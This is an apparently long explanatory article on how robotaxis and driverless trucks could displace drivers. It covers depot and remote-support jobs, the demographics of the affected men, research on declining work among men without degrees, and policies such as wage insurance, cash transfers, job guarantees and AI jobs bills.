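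The outlook for trucking is less clear. If driverless trucks take over highway driving, people would keep the harder work of backing into loading docks, driving through cities and handling awkward freight. Autor and Thompson's reasoning implies that pay for that work should rise, but Viscelli expected the local jobs to pay less. He may be right if many long-haul drivers already have the skills for local work and compete for it, because jobs pay well only when qualified people are scarce.

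None of this helps when a machine does the whole job. Phone navigation made driving easier, but a robotaxi needs no driver. Autor and Thompson also observe that new kinds of expert work usually benefit different workers from those who lost the old work.

### The work around robotaxis

Leah Kaplan, a doctoral student at George Washington University, told the Nashville Scene that when a taxi has no driver, the driver's work splits into several roles, including remote operators, customer support, maintenance and staff who respond to incidents (GW Engineering, *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment*, 2025). These jobs are easiest to see in Nashville, because Lyft's fleet company, Flexdrive, looks after Waymo's cars there.

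Flexdrive planned to create more than 70 full-time jobs in the Nashville area in 2026, along with a depot that could serve hundreds of cars, according to *Flexdrive by Lyft's Next Era of AV Fleet Management Starts in Nashville* (Parks, 2026). Half of the people it had hired by April were current or former Lyft drivers, who get priority for interviews. The company would charge, clean and maintain the cars whether passengers ordered them through Waymo's app or Lyft's, Axios reported in *Why Lyft could be Waymo's ideal ride-hailing partner* (2026).

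One of these jobs, advertised in Flexdrive's *Fleet Operations Associate (Day Shift)*, paid between $16.62 and $20.27 an hour, or about $34,600 to $42,200 a year. That is close to what stockers and delivery drivers earn. Shawn Carnes, the laid-off Nashville publicist, was making about $48,000 a year from driving, but had to pay for the car out of that. The depot job also comes with health insurance, a retirement plan and 15 days of paid leave, so it would be a better job for many drivers.

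This work is harder to get, though. Applicants need a high school diploma, one or two years of experience in a similar workplace, a clean driving record and the ability to lift 50 pounds. The job includes cleaning, calibrating sensors and handling data. The company will consider people with criminal records where the law allows. According to Lyft, the depot's first employee, Jonathan Baines, had driven for Lyft for more than ten years but had also run operations at the department store Nordstrom.

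Two former drivers told Business Insider that they preferred working at the depot, and one of them, Chauncy Thompson, liked its regular hours. Lyft had arranged the interviews, as Landymore (2026) pointed out in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*, so they may not have included unhappy workers.

The depots create few jobs compared with the amount of driving the cars do. If Nashville's cars each gave 170 rides a week, as California's do, 300 of them would do the work of roughly 510 to 640 full-time drivers. With 70 depot staff, that is one depot job for every seven to nine drivers. With 100 cars, it would be about one for every three, but each depot worker will probably look after more cars as the fleet grows. At 70 workers per 300 cars, Waymo's planned fleet of 20,000 would support about 4,700 depot jobs and do the work of 34,000 to 43,000 drivers.

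Remote support adds fewer jobs. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo (2026). Filling 70 posts around the clock takes about 300 full-time workers. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that roughly half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. That leaves about 150 jobs in the United States, compared with the 4,000 to 5,000 full-time drivers it would take to provide the same rides. A driver in Nashville or Los Angeles would have to move to get one of the remote support jobs.

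The industry has published larger numbers. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, estimated that putting 9 million autonomous vehicles on the road over 15 years would create 114,000 jobs, according to *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren't eliminating human jobs* (Burleigh, 2026). The group also expressed this as about 190 workers for every 1,000 vehicles, but that ratio counts only the vehicles added in a single year. Across all 9 million vehicles, the estimate comes to about 13 jobs per 1,000, including factory jobs that may be far from the cities where drivers lose trips.

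In the same article, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company had not eliminated jobs in the cities where it had operated for a few years. That could be true so far, since demand for rides has been growing. Waymo pays for some technicians' training, and Mawakana also mentioned the crews who wire charging stations. Wiring is among the best-paid work that robotaxis create, but electricians need four or five years to learn it.

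According to the Nashville Scene, the rest of the new work will be more technical than driving, and much of it will be remote. The Scene noted that driving has long been an entry-level job for immigrants and people without advanced training. A depot also hires only when it has a vacancy. Someone laid off on Friday could start driving for Lyft the following week, but might wait months for one of the company's 70 depot jobs.

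## What happens to men without degrees when this work disappears?

Robotaxis and driverless trucks would mostly displace men. Between 2014 and 2018, at least 91 percent of full-time truck drivers in the United States were men, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Black and Hispanic men could face disproportionate job loss* (2019). White men's share of these jobs had fallen considerably since the early 1980s.

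| Share of full-time truck drivers | 1979–83 | 2014–18 |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 84.0% | 55.1% |
| Black men | 9.2% | 16.0% |
| Hispanic men | 3.9% | 19.9% |
| White, Black and Hispanic women | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Everyone else | 0.8% | 4.9% |

These figures cover only people who work for trucking companies, so they leave out drivers employed by other businesses, such as supermarkets. A broader driving category that includes delivery drivers was the most common full-time occupation for Black men and the second most common for Hispanic men.

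Truckers earned 28.9 percent more a week than other workers with a high school education, but only 11.2 percent more an hour, because they worked 48 hours a week on average compared with 41.8. A trucker who moved to a typical job for someone with the same schooling would lose more pay from the shorter week than from the lower hourly rate.

Immigrants hold about 18 percent of US trucking jobs, close to their share of the whole workforce, but Abraham and colleagues found that 42 percent of new ride-hailing drivers in 2016 were born abroad. Some other fallback jobs also employ mostly men. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey, men make up roughly three quarters of security guards and freight laborers, but fewer than a third of cashiers.

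### London's two kinds of driver

London licenses its black cabs separately from private hire cars, which include Ubers. Black cab drivers must pass a test of London's streets called the Knowledge, which typically takes three to four years to master, according to TaxiPoint's *THE TRADE IS RETIRING*. Private hire drivers must be at least 21 and have held a driving license for three years, among other requirements.

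Transport for London's records from February 2017 show that about 98 percent of both cab drivers and private hire drivers were men, but the two workforces differed in ethnicity. Among drivers who gave their ethnicity, 82 percent of cab drivers were White British, compared with 9 percent of private hire drivers. Nearly half of the private hire drivers were Asian, and 21 percent were Black. A third of private hire drivers gave no answer, so these shares are approximate.

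Ethnicity also doesn't reliably show where someone was born. A 2019 study of Uber drivers in London by Thor Berger, Carl Benedikt Frey and two co-authors from Uber found that the drivers were overwhelmingly immigrant men, mostly from the bottom half of the city's income distribution. Most had left a permanent job to drive, so for many of them Uber was a better option rather than a last resort.

Self-driving taxis arrived in London in September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026). The headline's prediction fits the licensing records. London had 111,263 private hire drivers in late July, according to TaxiPoint's *TfL grants 701 new private hire driver licences in a SINGLE WEEK* (2026), and about 16,000 cab drivers. In January, 59 percent of the cab drivers were 56 or older, compared with 20 percent of private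 hire drivers, so many cab drivers could retire before robotaxis took much of their work.

Few of these drivers could expect severance pay. In England, 89.1 percent of taxi and private hire drivers described themselves as self-employed, according to the Department for Transport's *Taxi and private hire vehicle statistics, England, 2024* (2024).

### Fifty years of decline

In April 2026, 87 percent of American men aged 25 to 54 had a job, compared with 75 percent of women, according to the American Institute for Boys and Men's *What's really going on with men and work?*. The longest data series by education level tracks labor force participation, which counts people who have jobs or are looking for work. The figures below, for men aged 25 to 54, come from the Economic Policy Institute's *Men's prime-age labor force participation rate by education level, 1976–2024*.

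| Year | Men with a four-year degree | Men without | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 96.9% | 93.3% | 3.6 |
| 2000 | 95.8% | 89.9% | 5.9 |
| 2014 | 94.1% | 85.4% | 8.7 |
| 2024 | 94.2% | 86.3% | 7.9 |

About 40 million American men in this age group have no degree, so the seven-point fall in their participation since 1976 amounts to about 2.8 million men. Women's participation rose from about 57 percent in 1976 to 78 percent, although it has slipped since 2000 among women without degrees.

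The table probably understates the problem among US-born men. The survey excludes prisoners, and immigrant men without degrees, who are more likely to work than similar US-born men, have kept the average from falling further as their numbers have grown. *Working-Age, but Not Working, 1960 to 2025*, by the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favors less immigration, found a significant increase in the share of US-born men outside the labor force, particularly among those without a bachelor's degree.

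Most of the decline since 2000 came in recessions, and recoveries usually made up little of it. Among men without degrees, participation fell by 1.3 points after 2000 and regained only 0.3 by 2007. It then fell by 3.5 points and regained 0.9 by 2019.

Factories were cutting jobs throughout the early 2000s, but Kerwin Charles, Erik Hurst and Matthew Notowidigdo argued in 2016 that the housing boom hid much of the damage by creating construction jobs for men with the same level of education. When the housing market collapsed in 2007, men who might once have gone from a building site to a factory found that the factory jobs had gone too.

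In the pandemic recession, by contrast, participation fell by 1.8 points but had fully recovered by 2024. Employers across the economy were short of staff in those years, and warehouses expanded their workforce by almost half between early 2020 and 2022. Nobody has shown how much of the recovery came from low-barrier jobs, but the men who returned had more of them to choose from than men did after 2007. By 2025, transportation and warehousing was losing jobs.

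### Why men left work

Real hourly pay for the typical man with only a high school diploma fell by 18 percent between 1973 and 2015, Ariel Binder and John Bound reported in 2019. The fall in both pay and employment suggests that employers wanted fewer of these workers. If the men had simply lost interest in working, employers would have had to raise pay to attract them.

Studies of local areas support this. Charles, Hurst and Mariel Schwartz found that a 10-percentage-point drop in manufacturing's share of local employment in the 2000s lowered the employment rate by 3.7 points among men aged 25 to 54, and by 2.7 points among women. Katharine Abraham and Melissa Kearney reviewed research on the years from 1999 to 2018 and concluded that Chinese imports and industrial robots did the most to lower employment within age groups.

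Binder and Bound doubt that weak demand alone can explain the whole decline in participation. Participation is typically estimated to fall by 0.2 percent for each 1 percent cut in pay. At that rate, an 18 percent pay cut would have lowered participation among men without degrees from 93.3 to about 90 percent, but by 2015 it was 85.4. Participation also kept falling in the 1990s, when these men's pay was rising. Binder and Bound argue that lost jobs set off other changes that kept men out of work. For example, a man without steady work is less likely to marry, and a single man has less reason to accept a bad job.

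A Washington Post analysis published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) fits that account. It found that men outside the workforce are increasingly likely never to have married and to live with their parents, though it can't show whether being out of the workforce came first.

**Disability benefits.** The White House Council of Economic Advisers calculated in 2016 that the share of men aged 25 to 54 on federal disability insurance had risen from 1 to 3 percent since 1967, while their labor force participation had fallen by 7.5 points. Even if every additional recipient could have worked, benefits would explain about a quarter of the decline. The number of disabled workers on the program has fallen by about a fifth since its 2014 peak, partly because recipients reached retirement age. Participation among men without degrees rose by less than a point over the same decade.

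**Health and pain.** Men in this age group who are out of the labor force most often cite illness or disability as the reason. Alan Krueger found in 2017 that nearly half of them took pain medication every day. But the share citing illness or disability has fallen slightly over the past 30 years, according to the American Institute for Boys and Men, and losing a job can itself damage health. Krueger estimated that growth in opioid prescriptions could account for about 43 percent of the decline in men's labor force participation between 1999 and 2015, but Janet Currie and colleagues found no relationship between opioid prescriptions and men's employment.

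**Criminal records.** In a national sample that Shawn Bushway and colleagues followed to age 35, 64 percent of unemployed men had been arrested and 46 percent convicted. These figures don't show that criminal records caused the unemployment, since the same troubles can lead to both. Abraham and Kearney judged the effect of criminal records on national employment to be modest.

**Better leisure.** Mark Aguiar, Hurst and colleagues estimated that improvements in video games and recreational computing since 2004 had cut the working hours of men aged 21 to 30 by 1.5 to 3 percent. That could be a large part of the difference between how much younger and older men's hours fell. But better leisure can't explain a decline in work that began decades before 2004 and includes men in their forties. There is some sign of detachment among the young, though, as the share of men aged 16 to 24 who were neither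 studying nor looking for work rose from 4 to 8 percent between 1990 and 2024.

John Coglianese found in 2018 that men who briefly leave the labor force between jobs accounted for 20 to 40 percent of the decline in men's participation from 1977 to 2015. Higher earnings by wives and partners explained about half of the increase in these breaks, and many of the other men were living with their parents. Participation figures exaggerate the hardship of men who take such breaks. Most of the rest of the decline came from men who left the labor force permanently.

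Weak demand for workers ranks well ahead of the other causes of falling employment, at least since 2000. Disability benefits, higher minimum wages and criminal records come next, with smaller but measurable effects. Abraham and Kearney left drugs, leisure and changing attitudes to work unranked because the evidence was too thin. The American Institute for Boys and Men gives much the same order, though it draws on the same research.

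Automating fallback jobs would therefore add to the main cause of the decline. It would also affect men whom the other causes have already made less likely to work. A man with a sore back or an old conviction has fewer jobs to choose from, and a man with no family to support has less reason to take a poor one.

### Marriage and children

In *When Work Disappears* (2019), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson used the China trade shock to study young adults' family lives. They split each area's import exposure between industries that mostly employed men and those that mostly employed women. This let them separate a fall in men's earnings relative to women's from a general decline in the local economy.

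Where men's relative earnings fell, fewer young women married and fewer had children. Births to unmarried mothers fell less than births to married ones, so a larger share of mothers were single and more children grew up in poor single-parent homes. Young men were also more likely to be neither working nor studying, and more likely to die early.

Higher pay for men without degrees doesn't necessarily lead to more marriages. Kearney and Riley Wilson studied places where fracking had raised these men's pay. Births rose among both married and unmarried parents, but marriages did not increase. During the Appalachian coal boom of the 1970s, higher pay had led to more marriages. Kearney and Wilson suggest that social norms changed between the two booms.

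Many truckers are already married, so for them the risk is divorce. Charles and Stephens found in 2004 that a layoff made divorce more likely but a plant closing did not, even though both reduced family income. This may be because spouses see a layoff, but not a plant closing, as a reflection on the worker. If so, automation that visibly eliminated an occupation might do less damage to marriages than scattered layoffs of the same number of workers.

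### Deaths

Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter followed men in Pennsylvania who lost long-held jobs in the 1970s and 1980s. In the year after they lost their jobs, their death rate was 50 to 100 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and 20 years later it was still 10 to 15 percent higher. That would shorten the life of a man displaced at 40 by 1 to 1.5 years. Death rates rose most among the men who lost the most earnings, so a well-paid fallback job might prevent some of these deaths. The effect may be smaller for someone who has driven for an app for two years, because he has less to lose than a steelworker with 20 years at one mill.

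Researchers disagree much more about whether lost work also explains the rise in deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide. Anne Case and Angus Deaton called these "deaths of despair" and showed they had risen fastest among white Americans without degrees. They blamed a long deterioration in work, marriage and community, not just low income in a given year. Two studies of job losses also suggest a link. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott found more fatal overdoses in counties more exposed to Chinese imports, especially among white residents. Atheendar Venkataramani and colleagues found that five years after a car assembly plant closed, the local opioid death rate was 8.6 per 100,000 higher than in similar counties whose plants stayed open.

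Christopher Ruhm compared counties from 1999 to 2015 and concluded that economic decline explained less than a tenth of the rise in drug deaths. He attributes most of the rise to the drugs themselves. Abby Alpert and colleagues support this by comparing states after the painkiller OxyContin went on sale in 1996. A few states required doctors to use special prescription forms, so the manufacturer marketed the drug less there, and overdose deaths grew much more slowly than in other states.

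Recent trends also favor the supply explanation. Overdose deaths fell by about a quarter between 2023 and 2024, but work for men without degrees did not improve comparably. By 2022, the combined death rate from drugs, alcohol and suicide among Black Americans had passed that of white Americans, so the original focus on white workers no longer fits the data.

Job losses and the drug supply can both contribute to overdose deaths. A plant closing can raise overdoses in one county without explaining a national epidemic, and the number of deaths will depend on which drugs people there can get. The same job losses could therefore lead to many more deaths in one decade than in another.

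### What a job adds besides pay

Unemployment lowers life satisfaction and harms mental health by more than the lost income would explain, and the damage grows the longer someone is out of work. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) drew this conclusion from a review of research from many countries. All four researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops AI. Unemployed people's day-to-day mood often doesn't worsen, perhaps because many people don't enjoy their working hours.

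Retired people are usually content without a job, provided they chose to stop. Some unemployed people even become happier when they reach retirement age, although neither their income nor their routine has changed, so part of the harm of unemployment must come from failing to do what others expect of working-age people. Andrew Clark found in British data that unemployment hurt people less, especially men, where more of those around them were also out of work. If AI displaced many drivers in a city at once, each might feel less ashamed but find it harder to get another job.

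An experiment in a refugee camp in Bangladesh more cleanly separated the effects of work from those of income. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues gave some refugees a simple job and others the same amount of money without one. The job improved wellbeing substantially more than the cash, and 66 percent of the workers were willing to continue for a time without pay. The refugees had almost nothing else to do, so the result may overstate what work adds for an American with more ways to spend his time.

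Bad jobs may not improve well-being. Tarani Chandola and Nan Zhang followed unemployed British adults and found that those who moved into poor-quality work had more biological signs of chronic stress than those who stayed unemployed. London's Uber drivers were more satisfied with their lives than other workers but also more anxious.

### Would men take the care jobs?

Health care and social assistance accounted for 77 percent of US payroll growth in 2025. Women hold most of these jobs, including about nine in ten nursing assistant jobs, which are the quickest to enter.

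Pay is one obvious reason men stay away. Nursing assistants earn about 30 percent less an hour than truckers, and the weekly gap is more than 40 percent if the trucker works 48 hours and the assistant 40. More men have entered registered nursing, which pays better, and their share of those jobs has risen from about 3 percent in 1970 to around 12 percent, but becoming a registered nurse takes years of training.

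Men can also face bias from employers in occupations where most workers are women. Diana Galos and Alexander Coppock reanalyzed experiments in which researchers sent out matched job applications under men's and women's names, and found that employers in these occupations tended to favor the women. Some patients also prefer a woman to wash and dress them, which makes it harder for a nursing home to treat male and female applicants alike.

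Many men also feel that care work isn't for them, and the way recruiters try to change that may not work. Alexia Delfino varied the messages in a British recruitment drive for social workers. Showing a photograph of a man in the job did not bring in more men. Telling candidates that good applicants were likely to do well attracted more men, and those men performed better once hired. The candidates were university graduates, so it is unclear whether the same message would work on a 50-year-old trucker.

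Losing a job does seem to make some men more willing to do work done mostly by women. Jill Yavorsky and Janette Dill found that unemployed American men were more likely to enter mostly female occupations than men who changed jobs without being unemployed. The unemployed men who entered these occupations also avoided some of the loss of pay and status that usually follows unemployment.

Even a big shift of men into nursing assistant work would give them a limited number of jobs. If men filled one in ten of the 210,000 openings each year, they would get 21,000 jobs. Filling one in four would give them 31,500 more a year, fewer than the 34,000 to 43,000 full-time drivers whose work Waymo's planned fleet could do. Some of those jobs would otherwise have gone to women without degrees, who also need fallback jobs.

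## Could wage insurance or other public programs fill the gap?

A trucker who becomes a nursing assistant gives up about 30 percent of the old hourly wage. Wage insurance would reduce that loss by paying displaced workers part of the difference between their old wage and a lower new one. The United States offered it to some older workers from 2002 to 2022, as part of Trade Adjustment Assistance. There is no real private market for it. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) suggests that the people most likely to lose their jobs would be the first to buy a policy, which would make it hard to sell at a profit.

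### How the payments worked

To qualify, a worker had to be at least 50, have lost a job that the Labor Department attributed to foreign trade, and earn no more than $50,000 a year in the new one. The government then paid half the difference between the old pay and the new, for up to two years and up to $10,000 in total. The first column below shows Hyman and colleagues' example. The second uses median pay for a heavy truck driver who takes a job filling warehouse orders.

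| | Their example | Trucker to order filler |
|---|---|---|
| Old yearly pay | $50,000 | $58,600 |
| New yearly pay | $40,000 | $37,300 |
| Yearly gap | $10,000 | $21,300 |
| Half the gap | $5,000 | $10,650 |
| Total paid over two years | $10,000 | $10,000 (the cap) |
| Share of the two-year loss covered | 50% | 23% |

The trucker would use up the $10,000 in about 11 months. Few recipients had gaps that large. The average recipient claimed about $5,600, and 85 percent never reached the cap. The earnings limit also excluded some people with bigger losses, since a worker whose pay fell from $80,000 to $52,000 would have received nothing.

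The two years started when the worker found a job or when unemployment benefits ran out, whichever came first. Someone with 26 weeks of benefits who took a job a year after the layoff would have about 18 months of payments left.

Until 2009 the program was a pilot that paid only people who found work within 26 weeks, and few did. The permanent version dropped the deadline. It also covered part-time jobs for people in approved training, according to the Washington Employment Security Department's *Wage subsidies for older TAA-certified workers*. More than 30,000 people received payments between 2009 and 2021, at a total cost of about $170 million.

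Trade Adjustment Assistance, including its wage insurance, closed to newly laid-off workers in July 2022, although people already in the program kept their benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022). The program had 6,886 participants in fiscal year 2023, according to the fact sheet *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024), compared with around 200,000 a year just after the Great Recession. A 55-year-old who loses a job today to imports or a driverless truck cannot get wage insurance through the program.

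### What wage insurance did for workers just over 50

Hyman and colleagues used the age limit to measure the program's effect. A worker laid off at 50 and a half and one laid off at 48 are similar, but only the older one was fully eligible for wage insurance. Both could get the program's other benefits, which were retraining and up to three years of extended unemployment insurance. The economists linked trade petitions to wage records for 76,500 displaced workers from about 1,000 firms in 24 states and the District of Columbia.

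Federal disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To separate this effect from that of wage insurance, the economists looked at workers whose petitions the Labor Department had denied. Those workers faced the same disability rules but had no wage insurance, and their employment fell at 50. The economists subtracted that fall from the change among approved workers. At 55, when the disability rules loosen again but the wage insurance rules do not, they found no gain in employment.

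Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years after the layoff. The effect disappeared by the end of the fourth year, because most of the workers who were just too young to qualify had found jobs by then. Over the four years, eligible workers earned $18,260 more than these younger workers, not counting the insurance payments, a gain of 27 percent over the younger group's $68,630. The gain was similar for men and women, for workers of different races and education levels, and in counties with high and low unemployment.

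About two thirds of the extra earnings came from eligible workers being more likely to have a job. They found their first new job about three months sooner, and their starting pay was no lower. That is surprising, since a subsidy for low-paid work should lead people to accept lower pay. The probable explanation is that offers get worse the longer someone is out of work, so workers who accepted lower offers sooner avoided the worse ones that come later.

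The size of wage insurance's effect is uncertain. Hyman and colleagues checked their results against a model of job search, which predicted that wage insurance would shorten the time out of work by about a month and a half. That was half the reduction they had measured, though within the margin of error. Their estimate of the gain in earnings also ranged from about $12,000 to $22,000, depending on which layoffs they included.

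Even so, the program probably saved the government money. Payments and administration cost roughly $3,100 per eligible worker, while higher tax receipts and lower unemployment benefits were worth about $10,800, a net saving of $7,700. Slightly more than half of the $10,800 came from lower unemployment benefits, which lasted unusually long for these workers. A worker with the standard 26 weeks of benefits would save the government less by returning to work early. But the extra taxes alone would have covered the program's cost.

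The bigger doubt is whether a much larger program would work as well. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people making new unemployment claims were eligible for this one, so employers had no reason to consider it when setting wages. In Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's blog, the same economists warn that employers might offer lower wages if they knew that many applicants would receive a subsidy. Eligible workers may also have taken some jobs that would otherwise have gone to other job seekers. This effect is small when a few thousand people a year are involved, but it would be large if AI displaced hundreds of thousands at once.

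### Why Canada's trial had weaker results

Canada tested a more generous payment in the mid-1990s, but it helped much less. The Earnings Supplement Project covered 75 percent of the pay gap, up to $250 a week, for people who had lost a job after at least three years of continuous work. The researchers enrolled 8,144 people in five places, including Toronto and Winnipeg, and offered the supplement to a randomly chosen half.

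In the Earnings Supplement Project, the offer of a supplement raised the share of people who found full-time work within six months by 4.4 percentage points. But 15 months after the start, people offered the supplement earned 4.6 percent less on average than the other group, and the time spent on unemployment benefits had barely changed. The government's net cost was $1,340 for every person offered the supplement. *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project* (2010), by Jean-Pierre Voyer, whose organization ran the trial, gives these figures.

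The main difference from the American program seems to be the deadline. Canadians had to find a job of at least 30 hours a week within 26 weeks, and six in ten did not. Only two in ten received a payment, and those who did received $8,705 on average. In the United States, more than 30 percent of eligible workers who found a job took longer than 26 weeks, and the American pilot also had few participants while it had the same deadline. Germany offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over but required them to apply before starting the new job, and few took part even when researchers told them about the program.

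Another Canadian experiment supports this explanation. The Self-Sufficiency Project supplemented the earnings of long-term welfare recipients who found full-time work within a year. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for the Canadian Self-Sufficiency Project* (2022) describes sizable increases in employment and earnings in three randomized trials. The participants were starting from welfare, though, rather than from the loss of a well-paid job.

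The deadline may not be the only explanation. The Canadian trial included younger workers, who have more reason to hold out for a better job, and its participants did not have years of benefits to rely on. Random assignment also makes its results harder to dispute than those of an age comparison that uses denied applicants as a stand-in.

### No new job, no payment

Wage insurance pays nothing to people who don't find work, and there is little sign that it helps them. About 80 percent of the workers just under the American age limit found a job within four years. Eligibility raised that share by less than 1 percentage point, an effect the economists could not distinguish from zero. The program got people back to work sooner, but about one in five never collected anything because they never got a job. Voyer made the same point about Canada, where he thought a supplement was unlikely to succeed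 if even low-paid openings were scarce.

The earlier example shows how much wage insurance depends on fallback jobs. A worker earning $50,000 has a 6 percent chance each year of losing the job, and can then make $30,000 in a fallback job or $15,000 on unemployment benefits. If wage insurance covered half the gap between the old wage and the fallback wage, the worker would receive $40,000 in a fallback year.

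| Situation | Income in a bad year | Value of having the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| No wage insurance | $30,000 with the fallback, $15,000 without | 4.2% of consumption |
| Wage insurance | $40,000 with the fallback, $15,000 without | 6.1% of consumption |

Wage insurance raises the value of the fallback job by almost half. But if AI eliminates that job, the worker has $15,000 with or without the insurance, so the insurance is worth nothing. Wage insurance would therefore be a poor replacement for low-barrier jobs, though it would complement them well.

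Supporters of wage insurance can reply that it makes more jobs worth taking. Suppose the same worker would not accept less than $42,000. Half the gap between $50,000 and a $34,000 job is $8,000, so the payment would raise the worker's income in that job to $42,000. Warehouse work at the median wage of about $37,300 would then be acceptable, but fast food work at $31,200 still would not. Because the payments end after two years, someone who expects to stay in the job longer would value them less.

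In Canadian focus groups, displaced workers said the offer of wage insurance did not make them look harder or start sooner, but it did let them consider entry-level jobs in their own field and others. Nearly all of them ruled out moving. American records give less support to the idea that wage insurance widens the range of jobs workers consider, because eligible workers were no more likely than others to change industry.

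The reply also depends on the extra jobs having vacancies. If robotaxis and warehouse robots reduce hiring, wage insurance would encourage more people to apply for the remaining openings at stores and restaurants. Each would be better off with the payment, but they would be competing for the same jobs.

A program like the American one would not cover many drivers. A ride-hailing driver has no employer to announce a layoff and no fixed wage to compare with pay in the next job, and a driver who loses a third of their trips to robotaxis hasn't been laid off.

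### Longer benefits, cash and public jobs

Unlike wage insurance, unemployment insurance pays people while they are still looking for work. In the example, the worker received $15,000 from 26 weeks of benefits at $577 a week. Extending benefits to 52 weeks would raise that to $30,000, fully replacing the fallback job's pay for a year without work. But the benefits would end after that year, and many displaced workers earn less for much longer.

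Longer benefits also reduce the pressure to take a job. Economists compare programs by the value recipients get per dollar of net public cost, which accounts for changes in taxes and other benefits. Hyman and colleagues cite studies that put this value at 40 cents to a dollar for unemployment insurance, while retraining under Trade Adjustment Assistance returned $2.70. Wage insurance has no such ratio because it saved the government money overall. These calculations leave out the value of having an income in the worst months, so they understate how much unemployment insurance is worth.

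Extending benefits to gig workers is harder. Congress did it through Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, which covered self-employed people from 2020 until September 2021. States had to build the system in a few weeks and often could not verify what applicants had earned, and fraud was widespread. A permanent program could verify earnings with the platforms' payment records. It would need a rule for what counts as losing the work, since a driver can log off at any time. Someone would also have to pay the contributions, which no employer now pays for gig workers.

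Unconditional cash avoids those questions by paying everyone. In a large American trial, Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 people who received $50 a month. In results published in 2024, the $1,000 group worked about 1.3 hours less a week than the comparison group, and their income excluding the transfers was about $1,500 a year lower. Including the transfers, their income was still almost $10,000 a year higher.

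Finland's trial is more relevant to displaced workers because its 2,000 participants were already unemployed. They received 560 euros a month for two years, whether or not they found a job. In the second year they worked about six days more than the comparison group and reported greater well-being, though a change in the benefit rules that year makes the difference in work hard to interpret. Cash didn't cause people to give up work on a large scale in either country, but it also didn't bring many back to work.

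A payment of $1,000 a month would replace about a fifth of the median trucker's pay. Giving it to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year before any savings elsewhere, and most of the money would go to people who had not lost anything.

A public job guarantee comes closest to replacing a fallback occupation. The government offers a job at a set wage to anyone who asks, so openings don't run out. From 2020 to 2024, a pilot in the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl offered jobs to long-term unemployed residents. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner randomized the order in which people started and found large gains in income, security and social contact. But the town is small, and only a few dozen people took part in the first rounds.

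India has run the largest job guarantee, which entitled rural households to 100 days of paid work a year. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied a reform that made the program pay more reliably, which officials introduced in random order across areas with about 20 million people. Poor households' earnings rose by roughly 13 percent, and most of the gain came from private employers. Private wages went up because workers who could count on public work had a better alternative to private jobs. A guarantee could restore some of the bargaining power that workers lose when a fallback job disappears, even for those who never use the guarantee.

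Someone would have to find useful work for these people. At $15 an hour, a full-time job costs $31,200 a year in wages. Waymo's planned fleet could do the work of 34,000 to 43,000 full-time drivers, and hiring that many people would cost $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion a year, plus supervision and materials.

| Program | What it insures against | When it pays | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | A pay cut | After the worker takes a lower-paid job | Up to $10,000 per recipient; a net saving in the US study, a net cost in Canada's trial |
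| Longer unemployment insurance | A long search | While the worker looks | About $15,000 for another 26 weeks at $577 |
| Unemployment insurance for gig workers | Loss of app income | When the work dries up, which is hard to verify | Similar weekly benefits, with new contributions to collect |
| Unconditional cash | Low income from any cause | Always | $12,000 a year per adult at $1,000 a month |
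| Job guarantee | A lack of openings | When the worker asks for a job | $31,200 a year in wages, plus running costs |

All five programs would leave little for people who planned to drive a truck if their present job ended, and who still have that job. They have lost their fallback without losing any income. A permanent job guarantee would give them a new fallback, and longer unemployment insurance would give them part of one. Wage insurance limited to workers displaced by AI would help them only if AI also took their present job.

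### Bills in Congress and the taxes behind them

Several members of Congress have introduced bills on AI and jobs, but none had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends in January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it had not passed.

The bill that would do the most for unemployment insurance is the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, introduced it on October 23, 2026, with Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren as co-sponsors. It would set national minimum benefit standards, cover more kinds of workers, and provide 52 weeks of benefits when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

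Since 1984, the national unemployment rate has reached that 8.5 percent threshold only after the 2008 financial crisis and in the first months of the pandemic. If all 2.06 million heavy truck drivers lost their jobs and none found another, the rate would rise by only about 1.2 percentage points. The extra weeks would help in a broad collapse of employment, but not if AI eliminated one or two occupations in an otherwise healthy economy. The minimum standards and wider coverage would matter more in that case, because they don't depend on the unemployment rate.

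Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed public jobs instead. On August 7, 2026, he introduced a bill with Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California (Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). It would tax AI tokens, the small units of text that language models process, and spend the money on jobs if AI caused mass unemployment. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) says the jobs would be in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Construction would probably appeal more to displaced truckers than care work would.

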